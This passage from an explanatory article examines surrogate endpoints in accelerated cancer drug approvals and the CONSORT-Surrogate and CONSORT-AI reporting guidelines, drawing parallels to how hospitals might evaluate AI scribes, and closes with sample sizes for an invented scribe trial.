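These figures show that regulators can accept a surrogate provisionally and then fail to replace it with better evidence. They don't mean that 57% of the drugs were useless, since some trials were unfinished and others may have missed a benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that 34 of 102 confirmatory trials showed a significant effect on survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found a significant improvement.

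Early access nevertheless helped many people. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates what Medicare patients gained from accelerated approvals between 2012 and 2020, compared with waiting for confirmatory trials. About 179,000 patients got a drug early and together gained about 76,000 years of life, an average of five months each. But only 45% received a drug that extended survival, and 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. Three approvals produced 68% of the gain. Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

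Whether this was worthwhile depends on the value of those years and on side effects, which the total does not include. The total does show that early approval can do good on average even when most recipients don't live longer. A few large successes may outweigh many failures, provided that someone identifies and withdraws the failures.

The FDA has become stricter about accelerated approval. Li and Wei (2026) report in *SurroPilot* that the agency has withdrawn it from 31 cancer drugs, 25 of them since 2020, and that under its draft guidance it now expects a confirmatory trial to be under way when it approves a drug. Similarly, a hospital could wait to install an AI scribe until an audit of errors has begun, and set a date to switch the scribe off if the results haven't been reported.

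Switching software off is easier than withdrawing a cancer drug from patients who have no other treatment. But because most AI assistants have substitutes, the argument from urgent need is also weaker for them. A clinician without an AI scribe can still write notes, although a clinic with no specialists may have no substitute for a good diagnostic tool.

### Are good surrogates worth the investment?

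The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, defends surrogates because faster trials let researchers test more ideas and learn sooner from failures, and because they attract private investment. It cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where the FDA relied on short-term surrogates for 92% of approvals, with solid tumours, where the figure was 53%. Private research investment was 112% higher in blood cancers. The study estimated that each year cut from the time to market raises investment by 7% to 23%.

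This is a strong argument for valid surrogates, but the think tank also gives examples of bad ones. In 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, although several large trials had shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. The drug later left the market. A 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer found no published meta-analysis for 22 of them. Only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong links between effects on the surrogate and effects on patients.

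Validation can also be very slow. An effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials began in 2013 and succeeded in December 2025, even though researchers already had decades of suitable trial data. The fluoride trial described earlier is a reason not to assume that bone density is a valid surrogate for every drug that increases it.

The Institute for Progress concludes, "Not having good surrogates is a policy choice." The same is true of AI assistance, where hospitals could pay for studies that measure time and harm together, which nobody has yet done. The Institute's argument about investment also implies that if hospitals buy AI scribes for the minutes they save, developers have a reason to invest in saving minutes, whether or not this makes patients safer.

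Evidence gathered after release could make early decisions less risky. Duke Clinical Research Institute suggests that good data from routine care might justify earlier approval based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. It also warns that fragmented health systems and incompatible records make it hard to follow patients. Hospitals would have to fix these problems before release, or the evidence may never be collected.

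### What should investigators report?

Two extensions of CONSORT, the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials, bear on these problems. CONSORT-Surrogate applies when a trial's main outcome is a surrogate. Besides naming the outcome that the surrogate replaces, Manyara and colleagues want investigators to

- explain why they used a surrogate and give the evidence, or lack of evidence, that it is valid for this treatment and population;
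- state whether they chose the sample size to detect an effect large enough to predict a benefit;
- discuss whether the trial was large and long enough to detect harms;
- describe any plans to confirm the result on the true outcome;
- tell participants before they enrol that the trial uses a surrogate.

Manyara and colleagues found no published trial that had done the last of these well. In an earlier analysis they cite, only 37 of 109 trials with a surrogate as the main outcome discussed whether the surrogate was valid. For a trial of an AI scribe, an honest statement might be: "We measured time spent on notes. No randomised evidence links this to patient injury, and this trial was too small to detect a change in injuries."

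Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) set out CONSORT-AI in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. The guideline adds 14 items about the software and its use. Investigators must say which version of the algorithm they used, how people interacted with it, and whether others can obtain it. They must also report any analysis of *performance errors* (cases in which the AI failed to work as expected) or justify not having done one. Investigators decide what counts as an error, so error rates from two compliant trials may not be comparable.

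Many investigators omit this information. Ko and colleagues checked 74 reports on generative AI against CONSORT-AI and found that 23% fully reported the AI version and 36.5% fully reported performance errors. None of the 72 applicable reports fully explained how investigators handled missing or poor-quality input. The test was strict, because a report had to answer every relevant question to count. They also found that the checklist does not cover a language model's standing instructions or settings.

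*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, an earlier review of 65 trials of all kinds of medical AI, found high compliance overall, but a similarly low share of trials, about 20%, reported the AI's version. Without the version, a hospital can't tell whether the evidence applies to the product it is buying, and nobody can reuse the trial as BRIDGE requires.

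Only three of the 52 journals in that review required or recommended CONSORT-AI. Editors could enforce both checklists, but neither requires investigators to measure a safety outcome. A trial of 50 clinicians that reports only minutes per note can satisfy both if its authors disclose what they left out.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The sample sizes below are for the invented scribe trial and assume a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, 90% power, no clustering, and that everyone assigned the software uses it. If the claim is about injuries, investigators must count injuries or show that harmful errors are a valid surrogate for them.

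| Claim | Evidence it needs | Notes per group |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe saves time | Logged time falls relative to a randomised comparison group | 53, if quick notes rise from 40% to 70% |
| It does no added harm beyond a stated margin | The whole confidence interval for the change in harm lies below a margin set in advance | 18,100, for a margin of 0.5 points |
| It reduces harm | The whole confidence interval for the change in harm lies below zero | 16,100, if harmful errors fall from 2.2% to 1.7% |
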